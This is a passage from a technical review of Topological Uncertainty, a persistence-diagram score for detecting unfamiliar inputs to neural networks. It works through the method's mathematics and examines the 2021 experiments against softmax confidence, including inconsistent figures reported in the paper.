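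General persistence diagrams are also harder to compare because their points lie in the plane and two diagrams can have different numbers of points. The standard distance therefore allows a point to stay unmatched, with a penalty equal to its distance to the diagonal. The diagonal is the line on which a feature would appear and disappear at the same threshold, so short-lived features lie near it and have a small penalty if left unmatched.

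Lacombe and colleagues show that, for activation graphs, leaving points unmatched never gives a better matching. All the pieces appear at a common starting value $c$, which is at least as large as any edge weight. A piece that merges at edge weight $w$ has a lifetime of $c-w$, which is also the penalty for leaving its point unmatched. Leaving one point in each diagram unmatched adds $(c-w)+(c-w')$, which is at least $|w-w'|$, the penalty for matching the two points to each other. Because both diagrams have the same number of points, any unmatched points can be paired up without increasing the total penalty. The same holds with squared penalties, because $|w-w'|$ never exceeds the larger of the two lifetimes.

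### Why the reference is a position-by-position average

Lacombe and colleagues define the reference diagram as a Fréchet mean. This extends the ordinary average to any objects that have a distance between them: it is the object with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the objects in the set. For sorted lists, the sum splits into one separate problem per position. At position $i$, the task is to find the number $v$ that minimizes

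$$\bigl(w_i^{(1)}-v\bigr)^2+\dots+\bigl(w_i^{(M)}-v\bigr)^2$$

where $w_i^{(m)}$ is the $i$-th entry of the $m$-th training diagram. The ordinary average of those entries is the answer. The averages also come out in descending order, since every list they come from is in descending order.

In the example, the squared distance from {5, 4, 1} to each of the two training diagrams is 2/3, for a total of 4/3. Using the first training diagram, {6, 5, 1}, as the reference would give a total of 8/3.

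This is a special case of a general rule about distributions on a line. *Statistical data analysis in the Wasserstein space* (2019) states that the quantile function of the mean is the average of the individual quantile functions. A quantile function returns the value below which a given fraction of a distribution lies. For a list whose entries all count equally, it steps through the sorted entries. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) adds that the mean on a line is always unique.

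Diagrams in the plane lack this convenience. Suppose one diagram has points at two opposite corners of a square that lies far from the diagram's diagonal, and another has points at the other two corners. Matching the points along the horizontal sides gives the same total distance as matching them along the vertical sides, but the midpoints differ, so there are two equally good means. *A Geometric Condition for Uniqueness of Fréchet Means of Persistence Diagrams* (2022) looks for conditions that rule out such cases. The algorithm in *Fréchet Means for Distributions of Persistence diagrams* (2012) has a proof of local convergence only, so it may return a mean that is better than nearby diagrams but not the best overall. Lacombe and colleagues avoid these problems by discarding the first coordinate. This works well because, on a line, quantile functions turn the distance between distributions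 into an ordinary distance between vectors, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains.

The average loses information about spread. Two identical training diagrams of {5, 4, 1} would give the same reference as {6, 5, 1} and {4, 3, 1}. In the worked example, the third entry is 1 in both training diagrams, while the first entry ranges from 4 to 6. A new input that is off by 2 in the third position is therefore more surprising than one that is off by 2 in the first, but TU weights them equally. Dividing each difference by the usual variation at that position would correct this, but would require storing a second list for every reference.

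### Squares or absolute differences

The appendix of the paper describes a different distance from the main text. It defines a general family of distances with an exponent $p$ and then equates the paper's distance with the member for $p=1$, divided by $N$. That is the average absolute difference:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|w_i-w'_i|$$

For {6, 4, 3} and {5, 4, 1}, this gives 1 instead of 1.29. The root mean square is never smaller than the average absolute difference, and it gives more weight to a few large deviations, so the two can rank inputs differently. If the reference is {5, 4, 1}, an input with the diagram {6, 5, 2} differs by 1 everywhere and scores 1 on both measures. An input with {7.7, 4, 1} differs by 2.7 in one place, and scores 0.9 with absolute differences and 1.56 with the root mean square. Absolute differences therefore rank it as more familiar than the first input, and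 the root mean square ranks it as less familiar.

Only the root mean square fits the rest of the method. With absolute differences, the list {6, 3, 1} is as far from each training diagram as {5, 4, 1} is, so the Fréchet mean would no longer be unique, and the position-by-position average would be only one of many possible means. The version Lacombe and colleagues published at the 2021 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence keeps the root mean square formula, so it is reasonable to treat that formula as the definition and the appendix sentence as a mistake.

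### Variants

Lacombe and colleagues first introduce the comparison without averaging. For each layer, they take the distance to the nearest training diagram with the same predicted class. Their picture of the two-moons dataset, in which the score rises away from the training points, shows this nearest-diagram version rather than TU as they later define it.

The two versions give different scores when a class contains distinct groups. Suppose half of a class has diagrams near {6, 5, 1} and the other half near {4, 3, 1}, perhaps because people write the digit 7 with or without a crossbar. An input with the diagram {5, 4, 1} is at distance 0 from the average but about 0.82 from the nearest training diagram. An input that exactly reproduces a training diagram of {4, 3, 1} is about 0.82 from the average but 0 from the nearest training diagram. The nearest-diagram version is more sensible in both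 cases.

Its disadvantage is that it needs more storage and computation. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST and the 784–512–10 network, it has to keep about 109 million numbers instead of 18,160, and compare each new image with roughly 6,000 stored diagrams per layer instead of one.

Another option is to leave out some layers. Lacombe and colleagues used only the last two fully connected layers of their networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They present TU as a way to examine the whole network instead of just its output, but in these experiments they used it to examine only the final part, which is still more than softmax confidence takes into account.

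One can also compute the reference diagrams from a subset of the training data. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs averaged. If an entry has a standard deviation of 0.5 across a class, averaging 100 randomly chosen inputs estimates its mean to within about 0.05, and averaging 10,000 to within about 0.005. A few hundred inputs per class should be enough for the average, but setting the threshold may take more because it depends on the highest training scores.

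The last variant replaces the reference diagram with an empty one. Every point of the input's diagram is then matched to the diagonal, so the distance depends only on the lifetimes of the pieces. This distance is analogous to the neural persistence of Rieck and colleagues, but it is computed from activations and so has a separate value for each input.

The variant also needs a finite starting value, such as the 1 used in neural persistence. Lacombe and colleagues start every piece at infinity, which doesn't affect the distance between two diagrams of the same length but makes every distance to an empty diagram infinite. If the pieces in the diagram {6, 4, 3} instead start at 6, the largest edge weight, their lifetimes are 0, 2 and 3, and the root mean square is about 2.08. This number measures how uneven the connections are for this input, but it can't directly indicate whether the input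 is unfamiliar because it involves no comparison with the training data.

### How far a change in the input can move a diagram

A small change in an input can move its diagrams only by a limited amount. Lacombe and colleagues derive this limit by following the change through the network.

Suppose no activation in a layer changes by more than $\delta$. The total at unit $j$ of the next layer then changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights into that unit. Let $A_\ell$ be the largest such sum in layer $\ell$:

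$$A_\ell=\max_j\sum_i|W_\ell(i,j)|$$

In the earlier example, the weights into unit C are 2 and 1, and those into unit D are −1 and 4. Their absolute values sum to 3 for C and 5 for D, so $A_\ell$ is 5. ReLU and the sigmoid never increase the difference between two totals, so the next layer's activations change by at most $A_\ell\,\delta$. These factors multiply across layers.

An edge weight $|W_\ell(i,j)\cdot x(i)|$ changes by at most $|W_\ell(i,j)|$ times the change in $x(i)$. Since $|W_\ell(i,j)|$ is one term in a sum of at most $A_\ell$, no edge weight in layer $\ell$ changes by more than $A_1A_2\cdots A_\ell$ times the largest change in the input.

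The remaining step is to bound the change in the diagram by the change in the edge weights. Lacombe and colleagues use the stability theorem of topological data analysis, which implies that if no edge weight changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no entry in the diagram does either. Spanning trees also allow a more elementary argument. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves that a minimum spanning tree has the smallest possible total weight and the smallest possible weight at every position in its sorted list of edge weights. By symmetry, a maximum spanning tree has the largest $i$-th entry of any spanning tree of the graph. Changing every edge weight by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the $i$-th entry of each tree by at most $\varepsilon$, so the largest $i$-th entry also changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

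The root mean square of a set of differences is never larger than the largest of them, which gives

$$\mathrm{Dist}\bigl(D_\ell(x),D_\ell(y)\bigr)\le A_1A_2\cdots A_\ell\cdot\max_i|x(i)-y(i)|$$

If the example layer is the first one and the activation of A rises from 3 to 3.1, the diagram changes from {6, 4, 3} to {6.2, 4, 3.1}. The distance between the two diagrams is about 0.13, well within the limit of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

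Changing only a few edges has even less effect. *Randomly Weighted d-complexes* (2017) shows that changing $m$ weights changes at most $m$ of the values at which features disappear, a result that covers graphs and more general objects. In the example, raising the weight of edge B–C from 1 to 3.5 turns {6, 4, 3} into {6, 4, 3.5}. One entry rises by only 0.5, although the weight rose by 2.5, because B–C has no effect until it is heavier than A–D.

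In a network of realistic size, the limit is usually too loose to be informative. If the weights in the 784–512–10 network have an average absolute value of 0.04 at every unit, the two factors are about 31 and 20, and their product is about 640. If every pixel then changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on how far the second layer's diagram can move is about 6.4.

This would be a weakness in most applications of topological data analysis, where the data are noisy measurements of a shape and a small constant guarantees that noise barely affects the diagram. Lacombe and colleagues say that a small constant is not crucial for TU, because the score has to tell inputs apart. If the constant were 0.01, any two images with pixels between 0 and 1 would have diagrams within 0.01 of each other, even if one showed a digit and the other a shoe.

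However, the size of the constant doesn't by itself determine how well TU detects unfamiliar inputs. Multiplying all edge weights by 10 would multiply the constant and every TU by 10 without changing how inputs rank. Good detection requires the diagrams of unfamiliar inputs to differ more from those of familiar inputs than the familiar ones differ from each other, and an upper limit can't guarantee this. Lacombe and colleagues left the theoretical behaviour of the score to later work.

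The limit also applies to the diagrams, not directly to TU. If two inputs have the same predicted class, their scores can differ by no more than the average distance between their diagrams. If a small change to an input changes its predicted class, the method uses that class's reference diagrams instead, and the score can jump. In the worked example, the layer's diagram {6, 4, 3} is 1.29 from the reference {5, 4, 1} but would be about 2.65 from a second class's reference, {2, 2, 2}. The score can therefore be discontinuous at the border between two classes, where many misclassified inputs lie.

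Multiplying an input by 10 multiplies every edge weight in the first layer's graph by 10, and so every entry in its diagram. In the example, {6, 4, 3} becomes {60, 40, 30}, and its distance from {5, 4, 1} grows from 1.29 to about 41. If the score includes the first layer, it therefore rises without limit as an input moves away from the origin, far beyond the training data, whereas softmax confidence tends to 1. Like the theorem of Hein and colleagues, this result has little relevance to images.

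### Running time

Computing TU takes much longer than reading off the softmax confidence. For a layer with 784 input units and 512 output units, converting the edge weights into the software's format takes most of the time, up to 0.9 seconds, while finding the tree takes 0.03 seconds. Lacombe and colleagues used Gudhi, a library for topological data analysis, and found it faster than the general-purpose libraries NetworkX and SciPy.

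At 0.93 seconds per image, the training pass over all 60,000 MNIST images would take about 15.5 hours for this one layer, or about half an hour without the conversion. Using 100 images per class would cut the 15.5 hours to about 15 minutes. Comparing a new diagram with its reference takes only 1,295 subtractions, which adds almost no time.

The time to find a spanning tree grows slightly faster than the number of edges, which is the product of the two layer sizes. A layer with 4,096 units on each side has about 42 times as many edges as the layer timed above. If the measured times scale in proportion, the conversion would take about 38 seconds per input and the tree somewhat over a second.

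Convolutional layers also take a lot of computation, but for a different reason. A layer that slides 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, across a 32-by-32 colour image has only 864 connection weights. But each filter is applied at 900 positions, and each position produces an output unit with 27 edges. The activation graph therefore has 777,600 edges, nearly twice as many as the fully connected layer's, and its diagram has 31,871 entries.

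## 2021: the first experiments against softmax confidence

Lacombe and colleagues tested TU on three tasks: detecting OOD inputs, choosing the most suitable of several trained networks, and noticing when a stream of inputs drifts away from the training data. They used only small networks and compared TU only with softmax confidence, not with the energy score, which Liu and colleagues had published the year before.

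The 2021 conference version of Lacombe and colleagues' paper has the same results table and in-text numbers as the longer preprint. It has no appendix, so only the preprint describes the network designs, the test with blurred digits, and the test in which a digit network received pictures of clothing.

### Molecules and random graphs

The best results came from two chemistry datasets, MUTAG with 188 molecules and COX2 with 467. Each dataset has two classes and describes molecules as graphs, with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges. These graphs are the network's inputs, not the activation graphs that TU builds inside it.

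A fully connected network needs a fixed number of inputs, so Lacombe and colleagues turned each molecule into 40 numbers. Thirty are eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, a matrix that records which vertices are connected. A graph has as many of these eigenvalues as vertices, so molecules with fewer than 30 atoms get zeros in the remaining places. The other ten numbers summarize how much heat would stay at each vertex if it spread along the edges for a fixed time. The method comes from *PersLay* (Carrière, Chazal and colleagues, 2019), a paper on classifying graphs that shares five authors with the TU paper.

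The network had one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and two outputs. Batch normalization rescaled the inputs and the hidden activations. TU covered the entire network and used two lists of numbers for each molecule, one with 71 numbers and one with 33.

Accuracy was about 88% on MUTAG and 78% on COX2. *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space* (2026) reports 365 inactive and 102 active molecules in COX2, so always answering "inactive" would be right 78.2% of the time. Carrière and colleagues also reached 78.2% using only features of this kind. The COX2 network may therefore have learned little beyond which class is more common.

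Each network then received unfamiliar graphs, both the molecules from the other dataset and 100 random "fake" graphs of roughly the right size. All figures are percentages.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar graphs | Confidence, AUROC | Confidence, FPR at 95% TPR | TU, AUROC | TU, FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Fake MUTAG | 1.7 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| MUTAG | COX2 | 31 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
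| COX2 | Fake COX2 | 1.4 | 91.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| COX2 | MUTAG | 1.1 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

TU separated the groups almost perfectly, but the groups were also very easy to separate. Lacombe and colleagues meant the fake graphs to have the same average number of vertices and edges as the real molecules. For each fake, they drew a vertex count $n$ and an edge count $m$ from the dataset's own distributions and then joined each pair of vertices with probability $m/n^2$. A graph with $n$ vertices has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of edges is

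$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{n^2}=\frac{m}{2}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)$$

This is slightly less than half of $m$. If the code follows the published formula, an average fake MUTAG graph has about 9 edges instead of 20, and an average fake COX2 graph has about 21 instead of 44.

A graph with 18 vertices and 9 edges has at least 9 separate pieces, whereas Carrière and colleagues report that every molecule in MUTAG and COX2 is connected. The network's inputs contain this information directly, because the normalized Laplacian has one eigenvalue of zero for each piece. The second-smallest eigenvalue is positive for every real molecule and zero for every graph in more than one piece, so checking it would catch nearly all the fake graphs without a neural network.

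Correcting the formula would not have made the test much harder. With the intended number of edges, the fake graphs would still have averaged about two isolated vertices in the MUTAG version and about five in the COX2 version, because randomly placed edges tend to miss some vertices.

The two real datasets are also easy to tell apart because their molecules differ in size. An average MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms, so about 12 of its 30 eigenvalue inputs are filler zeros. An average COX2 molecule has 41 atoms and needs no filler. The AUROCs of 99.8% to 100% show that TU responds to large differences in the input, but not that it is better than a simple distance computed on the 40 input numbers, which Lacombe and colleagues did not try.

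### Why confidence pointed the wrong way

On three of the four graph tests, softmax confidence had an AUROC below 2%. The networks gave almost all the unfamiliar graphs a confidence near 100% and gave lower confidence to the molecules they had trained on. Reversing the score turns 1.7% into 98.3% and 1.1% into 98.9%, which is nearly as good as TU. But a user who followed Hendrycks and Gimpel would have treated low confidence as the warning and accepted nearly every unfamiliar graph.

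Lacombe and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. One likely cause is batch normalization of the inputs, which subtracts each feature's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. The thirtieth eigenvalue is a filler zero for nearly every MUTAG molecule, so its standard deviation is close to zero. TensorFlow, which they used, adds 0.001 to the variance by default to avoid dividing by zero. If a feature is 0 for every training molecule and 1 for a new one, batch normalization turns the 1 into about 32, while normalized training features are typically around 1 in size.

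An input this extreme is far from the training data, even though the eigenvalues themselves always lie between 0 and 2, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues suggests that the network's confidence will be high. They also multiplied images of random noise by a growing constant until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median constant was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The networks and data were different, but these results suggest that a factor of 32 is more than enough to produce high confidence.

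The same extreme values would also raise TU, since the weight of every edge leaving an input unit is proportional to that unit's activation. If this explanation is right, confidence and TU rose for the same reason, and the only difference is that a rise in TU counts as a warning.

The COX2 network's weak training probably added to the effect. A network that has learned only the class proportions gives every training molecule a confidence of about 78%. Any unfamiliar graph that produces a wider gap between the logits then gets a higher confidence than the training molecules.

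The comparison is also uneven for a reason that has little to do with topology. TU measures how far an input is from typical values in either direction, whereas the baseline flags only low confidence. A more even comparison would use a baseline that averages the confidence of the training inputs in each class and flags any input whose confidence is far above or below that average. If the average were 0.78, an unfamiliar graph with a confidence of 0.999 would be 0.219 above it and could stand out clearly. Lacombe and colleagues did not run such a control, so it is unclear how much of the gap on graphs comes from the spanning trees and how much from measuring differences in both directions. The control would fail for a network whose training confidences are already close to 1, because an unfamiliar input's confidence could not be much higher.

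### Photographs, digits and noise

For images, Lacombe and colleagues took a small convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial, trained it on CIFAR-10, and tested it on six kinds of unfamiliar image. Two were the grey pictures of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which they padded with a black border to 32 by 32 pixels and copied into all three colour channels. The third was SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers, and the fourth was DTD, which contains photographs of textures, from which they cut random patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The last two were noise, with each pixel value drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in one set and from a normal distribution centred on 0.5 in the other.

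The table gives their results in per cent and adds the AUROC that confidence would have with its sign reversed.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence, AUROC | Confidence reversed, AUROC | TU, AUROC | TU, FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.3 | 41.7 | 94.7 | 25.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.9 | 45.1 | 86.4 | 65.6 |
| SVHN | 27.6 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 83.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 32.6 | 67.4 | 57.3 | 90.3 |
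| Uniform noise | 31.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 | 59.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 18.8 |

TU did best on images that look nothing like a colour photograph. An MNIST digit is mostly black and has no colour, so counting black pixels might detect it too. House numbers and textures are a more realistic test, because they are ordinary colour photographs of things outside the ten classes. TU was weak on both. Its false-alarm rate on textures was 90.3%, compared with 95% for random guessing. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that the method performs poorly on textures but conclude that it reliably improves on the baseline.

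That conclusion depends on the sign of the confidence baseline. With the sign reversed, confidence beats TU on house numbers (72.4% to 65.8%) and textures (67.4% to 57.3%), but does worse than before on the two sets of grey pictures. Averaged over all six sets, confidence scores 39% as published and 61% reversed, while TU scores 79%. TU also scored above 50% on every set, so the user never has to guess its direction. This consistency is better evidence for the method than its lead on any single set.

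The baseline was unusually weak. With a larger network, Hein and colleagues got an AUROC of 85.0% from plain softmax confidence on the same pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. TU's 65.8% is a clear improvement on 27.6%, but this doesn't show that TU would improve on the confidence of a well-trained network. A small network may assign low confidence to many of its own training photographs, so unfamiliar images could get higher confidence.

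We also probably can't learn anything from these results about examining the whole network. Lacombe and colleagues don't name the layers they used for the CIFAR-10 network, but their released code reads only fully connected layers. The scores in the table therefore probably leave out the convolutional layers, as those for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks do. If so, the molecule networks are the only ones in the OOD tests that TU covered from input to output, and they have just two layers of connections.

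### Figures that contradict each other

In another OOD test, reported in the preprint's appendix, a network trained on MNIST digits received images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. TU had an FPR of 5% and an AUROC of 98%. The figures given for softmax confidence, an FPR of 0% and an AUROC of 64%, can't both be right.

A general rule makes it possible to check the other results as well. Let $f$ be the FPR at 95% TPR. At that threshold, 95% of the positives lie above a share $1-f$ of the negatives, so

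$$\text{AUROC}\ge 0.95\,(1-f)$$

This holds whichever group counts as the positives. For the COX2 network, the published FPR of 91.2% requires an AUROC of at least 8.4%, but the table lists AUROCs of 1.4% and 1.1%. Both rows are therefore also wrong, in the conference version and the preprint.

The row for the MUTAG network and COX2 molecules may contain another mistake. Its AUROC for confidence is 31, the only one in the table without a decimal place, and the other three graph tests have values between 1 and 2. If 31 is a misprint for 3.1, this row also breaks the rule, because an FPR of 93.0% is only possible with an AUROC of at least 6.7%. The CIFAR-10 rows and all the TU figures follow the rule, but they could still be wrong.

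In every contradictory row, the AUROC is too low for the FPR printed beside it. The code may have computed the area under the curve from a limited set of thresholds and missed the end of the curve. In that case, softmax confidence performed better than published. Alternatively, the FPRs could be wrong, and an FPR of about 99% would fit the COX2 rows.

For the molecule networks it makes little difference which number is wrong, because confidence did badly on both measures. For digits against clothing it changes the result. If the FPR of 0% is correct, confidence has an AUROC of at least 95% and beats TU on false alarms, whereas if the AUROC of 64% is correct, TU is much better. The FPR seems more likely to be correct, because Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97.2% for softmax confidence on the same pair of datasets. TU's AUROC of 98% would then be about the same as the baseline's.

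### Training inputs as the familiar cases

A fair test of detection should compare unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones that the network was not trained on. Lacombe and colleagues instead describe the familiar inputs in their OOD tests as training inputs, and their plots show the training set's scores beside those of the unfamiliar sets.

This tends to favour TU, because training inputs are probably closer to the reference diagrams than new inputs of the same kind. Softmax confidence gets a similar advantage, since networks are usually more confident on their training data, which makes its low AUROCs on SVHN and textures even more striking.

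The effect can't have been decisive for the molecules, because the groups hardly overlapped. It matters more for house numbers and textures. With TU's AUROC at 57.3%, a slight rise in the scores of the familiar photographs could bring it close to chance. The other two tasks don't have this problem, because Lacombe and colleagues used test images for both.

### Choosing among 45 networks

Someone with unlabelled images may want to know which of several pretrained networks suits those images best. Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018) devised a test for this problem in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*. They trained 45 networks, one for each pair of classes in a ten-class dataset. They then treated each pair in turn as new data and asked which networks would classify it well.

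A network trained on one pair of digits can sometimes classify another pair accurately. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested three networks on images of 0 and 4. The one trained on 0 and 4 was 99.95% accurate, the one trained on 0 and 9 was 96.08% accurate, and the one trained on 0 and 5 was only 63.41% accurate. Their selection method picks the network whose decision boundary, the border between two classes, is closest in complexity to that of the new data. To measure complexity, the method links nearby points from opposite classes, counts the connected pieces and loops that form at different scales, and adds up the counts. The new data had a complexity of 479, and the three networks had complexities of 479, 525 and 1,058.

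Lacombe and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with TU as the criterion. They drew 200 test images for each pair of classes, fed them to all 45 networks and averaged each network's TU over each set of 200. A low average means that the images activate the network much as its training images did, so the network should suit them.

For images of 0 and 1, the network trained on those two digits had a low average TU and high accuracy. The network trained on 7 and 4 had an average TU of 0.49 and was about 75% accurate. The one trained on 7 and 6 had the highest TU and low accuracy.

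Both groups summarized their results as the average accuracy of the five networks that a method ranks best minus that of the five it ranks worst. The table gives this difference in percentage points, including the figures that Lacombe and colleagues quote for the boundary method.

| Selection method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest TU | 14.8 | 12.6 |
| Highest softmax confidence | 6.6 | 4.7 |
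| Closest boundary complexity | 10.5 | 23 |

TU did more than twice as well as confidence on both datasets. It did better than the boundary method on MNIST and worse on Fashion-MNIST. Lacombe and colleagues point out that the two topological methods suit different situations. The boundary method needs labels for the new images. TU doesn't, but it requires running the images through every network, which the boundary method avoids.

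Lacombe and colleagues estimate that a perfect method would gain about 50 points. They assume that the best networks separate the two classes completely and that the worst put every image in the same class, which gives 50% accuracy. TU achieved between a quarter and a third of the estimated gain. The estimate is probably too high, because only one of the 45 networks was trained on the right pair of classes, and the other four in the top group would have to separate those classes by luck.

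Including the matching network also inflates the gains. If the mismatched networks average 75%, like the one trained on 7 and 4 in the example, then including the matching network, at nearly 100%, in the top group of five raises the group's average by about 5 points, even if the other four are no better than the rest. Users mostly need help when no network in the collection was trained on their exact problem, and leaving out the matching network would have tested that case.

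A network with large connection weights tends to give every input a high TU, familiar or not, so choosing the network with the lowest TU favours those with small weights. Lacombe and colleagues compared TU values without correcting for this. Dividing each network's TU by its average TU on its own training inputs would remove most of the bias and might also improve the method's results.

### Corrupted and blurred digits

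The last experiment uses shifted inputs, which still belong to one of the familiar classes. Lacombe and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and took 1,000 test images, 100 of each digit. They then inverted randomly chosen pixels, turning black to white and white to black, and increased the number from 0 to 500 of the 784 pixels in each image.

As the number of inverted pixels grew, the average TU rose and the network's accuracy fell sharply. Softmax confidence stayed close to 1 throughout and gave users no warning of the errors, even at 392 inverted pixels. At that point each pixel is as likely to be inverted as not, so almost no trace of the digit remains and no classifier could do much better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing.

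As Lacombe and colleagues increased the blur on the digits, TU rose again, but this time confidence fell along with accuracy, so either score would have revealed the problem. As in the OOD tests, the advantage of TU is that it moved in the same direction for both kinds of damage.

They suggest using the score to monitor a network in operation. An operator would record the TU of each day's inputs and investigate if the distribution suddenly changed. A shift is much easier to detect in a batch than in a single input. If a shift raises TU by a tenth of its standard deviation, the AUROC for separating shifted from unshifted inputs is only about 53%, assuming normally distributed scores. But the average over 1,000 inputs would rise by about three times its standard error, which is enough to notice.

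TU can change without a drop in accuracy. In a ReLU network without biases, halving the brightness of an image halves every activation and every logit, so the predicted class stays the same. It also halves every number in the persistence diagrams. A diagram of {6, 4, 3} becomes {3, 2, 1.5}, and its distance from the reference {5, 4, 1} grows from 1.29 to 1.66, so TU would rise although the network made no additional mistakes. Lacombe and colleagues found a link between TU and accuracy in all their experiments, but they state that nothing guarantees it without further assumptions about the data.

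The corruption test is the closest they came to testing misclassification detection, but it only compares whole batches. To catch individual errors, a user needs wrong predictions to have a higher TU than right ones within the same batch. Suppose 100 clean images all have a TU of 1 and the network gets one of them wrong, while 100 corrupted images all have a TU of 3 and it gets 50 wrong. Within each batch, TU can't distinguish wrong predictions from right ones, so its AUROC is 50%. Mixing the batches raises the AUROC to 82%, but only because most of the errors are in the corrupted batch.

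The published curves would look much the same whether TU identifies individual errors or only the level of corruption. Lacombe and colleagues did not compare the TU of correctly and incorrectly classified images at a fixed level of corruption, which is needed to distinguish the two possibilities.

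## 2022 to 2024: what the diagrams record and what they discard

TU rose for most of the unfamiliar and corrupted inputs that Lacombe and colleagues tested, but their experiments don't show which property of the diagrams made it rise. The cause could be how a layer's units connect, or something simpler, such as the overall size of the activations. Part of the answer follows from the mathematics of the diagram, and later experiments help with the rest.

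### Activation size and inactive units

A layer's diagram grows in proportion to its activations, so doubling the activations turns {6, 4, 3} into {12, 8, 6}. Doubling the network's input doubles the first layer's diagram exactly, but later layers' diagrams only approximately, because the biases don't double.

TU therefore partly measures activation size, and one can calculate how much. Treat the diagram and the reference as vectors $D$ and $R$, with lengths $\|D\|$ and $\|R\|$ and an angle $\theta$ between them. The sum of squared differences then splits into two terms:

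$$\sum_i (w_i-w'_i)^2=\bigl(\|D\|-\|R\|\bigr)^2+2\,\|D\|\,\|R\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term depends only on the sizes of the two lists. The second is zero if their entries are in the same proportions. For {6, 4, 3} and the reference {5, 4, 1}, the terms are about 1.8 and 3.2, so size accounts for roughly a third of the total. Doubling the first list to {12, 8, 6} raises the terms to about 83.5 and 6.5, so size accounts for 93%. The distance rises from 1.29 to 5.48, and a detector that measured only the list's size would flag the doubled input almost as strongly.

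The diagram also shows how many input units are inactive, because each one adds a 0 to the list. If at least one input unit is active and no connection weight is zero, all the active input units and all the output units merge at positive weights, so the number of zeros equals the number of inactive input units.

For a final layer with 512 input units, 200 of them active, and ten output units, the diagram has 312 zeros and 209 positive entries. If an unfamiliar image activates only 150 input units, its diagram has 50 more zeros, which increases the distance from the reference wherever the reference is positive in those positions.

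### Entries that are rescaled activations

Girrbach and colleagues prove that the heaviest edge at any unit always belongs to the maximum spanning tree. The filtration adds this edge before any other edge at the unit, so the unit is still isolated and the edge must merge it with another component. They apply the result to graphs of trained weights, but the argument works for any weighted graph, including an activation graph.

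All the edges that leave input unit $i$ share its activation, so the heaviest of them weighs

$$|x(i)|\cdot\max_j|W(i,j)|$$

The second factor is fixed once training ends, so each input unit contributes one entry equal to its activation multiplied by a constant. In the example with the diagram {6, 4, 3}, unit A contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and unit B contributes 1 × 4 = 4. Only the entry of 3 depends on how the pieces connect.

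In a layer with $m$ input and $n$ output units, this accounts for $m$ of the $m+n-1$ entries. For the layer with 784 input and 512 output units, that is 784 of 1,295 entries, or 61%. For a final layer with 512 input and ten output units, it is 512 of 521, or 98%. In the second layer of the molecule networks, it is 32 of 33.

In a final layer, TU is therefore close to a comparison between two sorted lists of rescaled activations, which can be computed without a spanning tree. The few remaining entries can still matter, since they often belong to the most active units and may be large. A sorted list of activations also contains far more information than a single confidence value, so it could be a good basis for a detector.

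### Different units, same diagram

The diagram doesn't show which units produced its entries. Suppose a layer has the connection weights

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Activations of (3, 1) give edge weights of 6, 3, 1 and 2, and activations of (1, 3) give 2, 1, 3 and 6. Both inputs have the diagram {6, 3, 2}. The output units total (7, 5) for the first input and (5, 7) for the second, so if this is the last layer, the network assigns the inputs to different classes.

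TU compares each input with the reference diagram of its predicted class, which helps if the classes have different typical diagrams. Here the diagrams may be nearly the same. If the training inputs of one class have activations near (3, 1) and those of the other near (1, 3), both reference diagrams are about {6, 3, 2}. This does no harm as long as each input is normal for its class. The risk is that an unfamiliar input produces the usual diagram of its predicted class through unusual units.

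For example, let three hidden units P, Q and R have connection weights of (2, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) to two output units, and let every training input of the first class have activations of (3, 0, 1). A new input with activations of (0, 3, 1) activates Q instead of P, unlike any training input of that class. Its diagram is still {6, 3, 2, 0}, the same as the reference, so its distance is 0. Its logits are also the same as theirs, (7, 5), so softmax confidence and the energy score would not distinguish it either.

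Other layers can recover some of this information. The previous layer determines whether P or Q is active, and its diagram may differ between the two inputs. Later layers help if they receive different activations. Suppose the totals (7, 5) and (5, 7) from the two-unit example feed into a layer with the weights 2, −1, 1 and 4 used earlier. The diagrams are then {20, 14, 7} and {28, 10, 7}, which are easy to tell apart. But the inputs that use P and Q pass on identical activations, so all later diagrams are also identical. Even when one layer reveals a difference, averaging over many layers dilutes it.

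*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by comparing activation graphs edge by edge. It averages the graphs of each class's training inputs and measures the Euclidean distance between a new graph and each average. For the input that uses Q instead of P, this distance is about 9.5 instead of 0. But the method has to store every edge weight in the layer for each class, instead of a short list.

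### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

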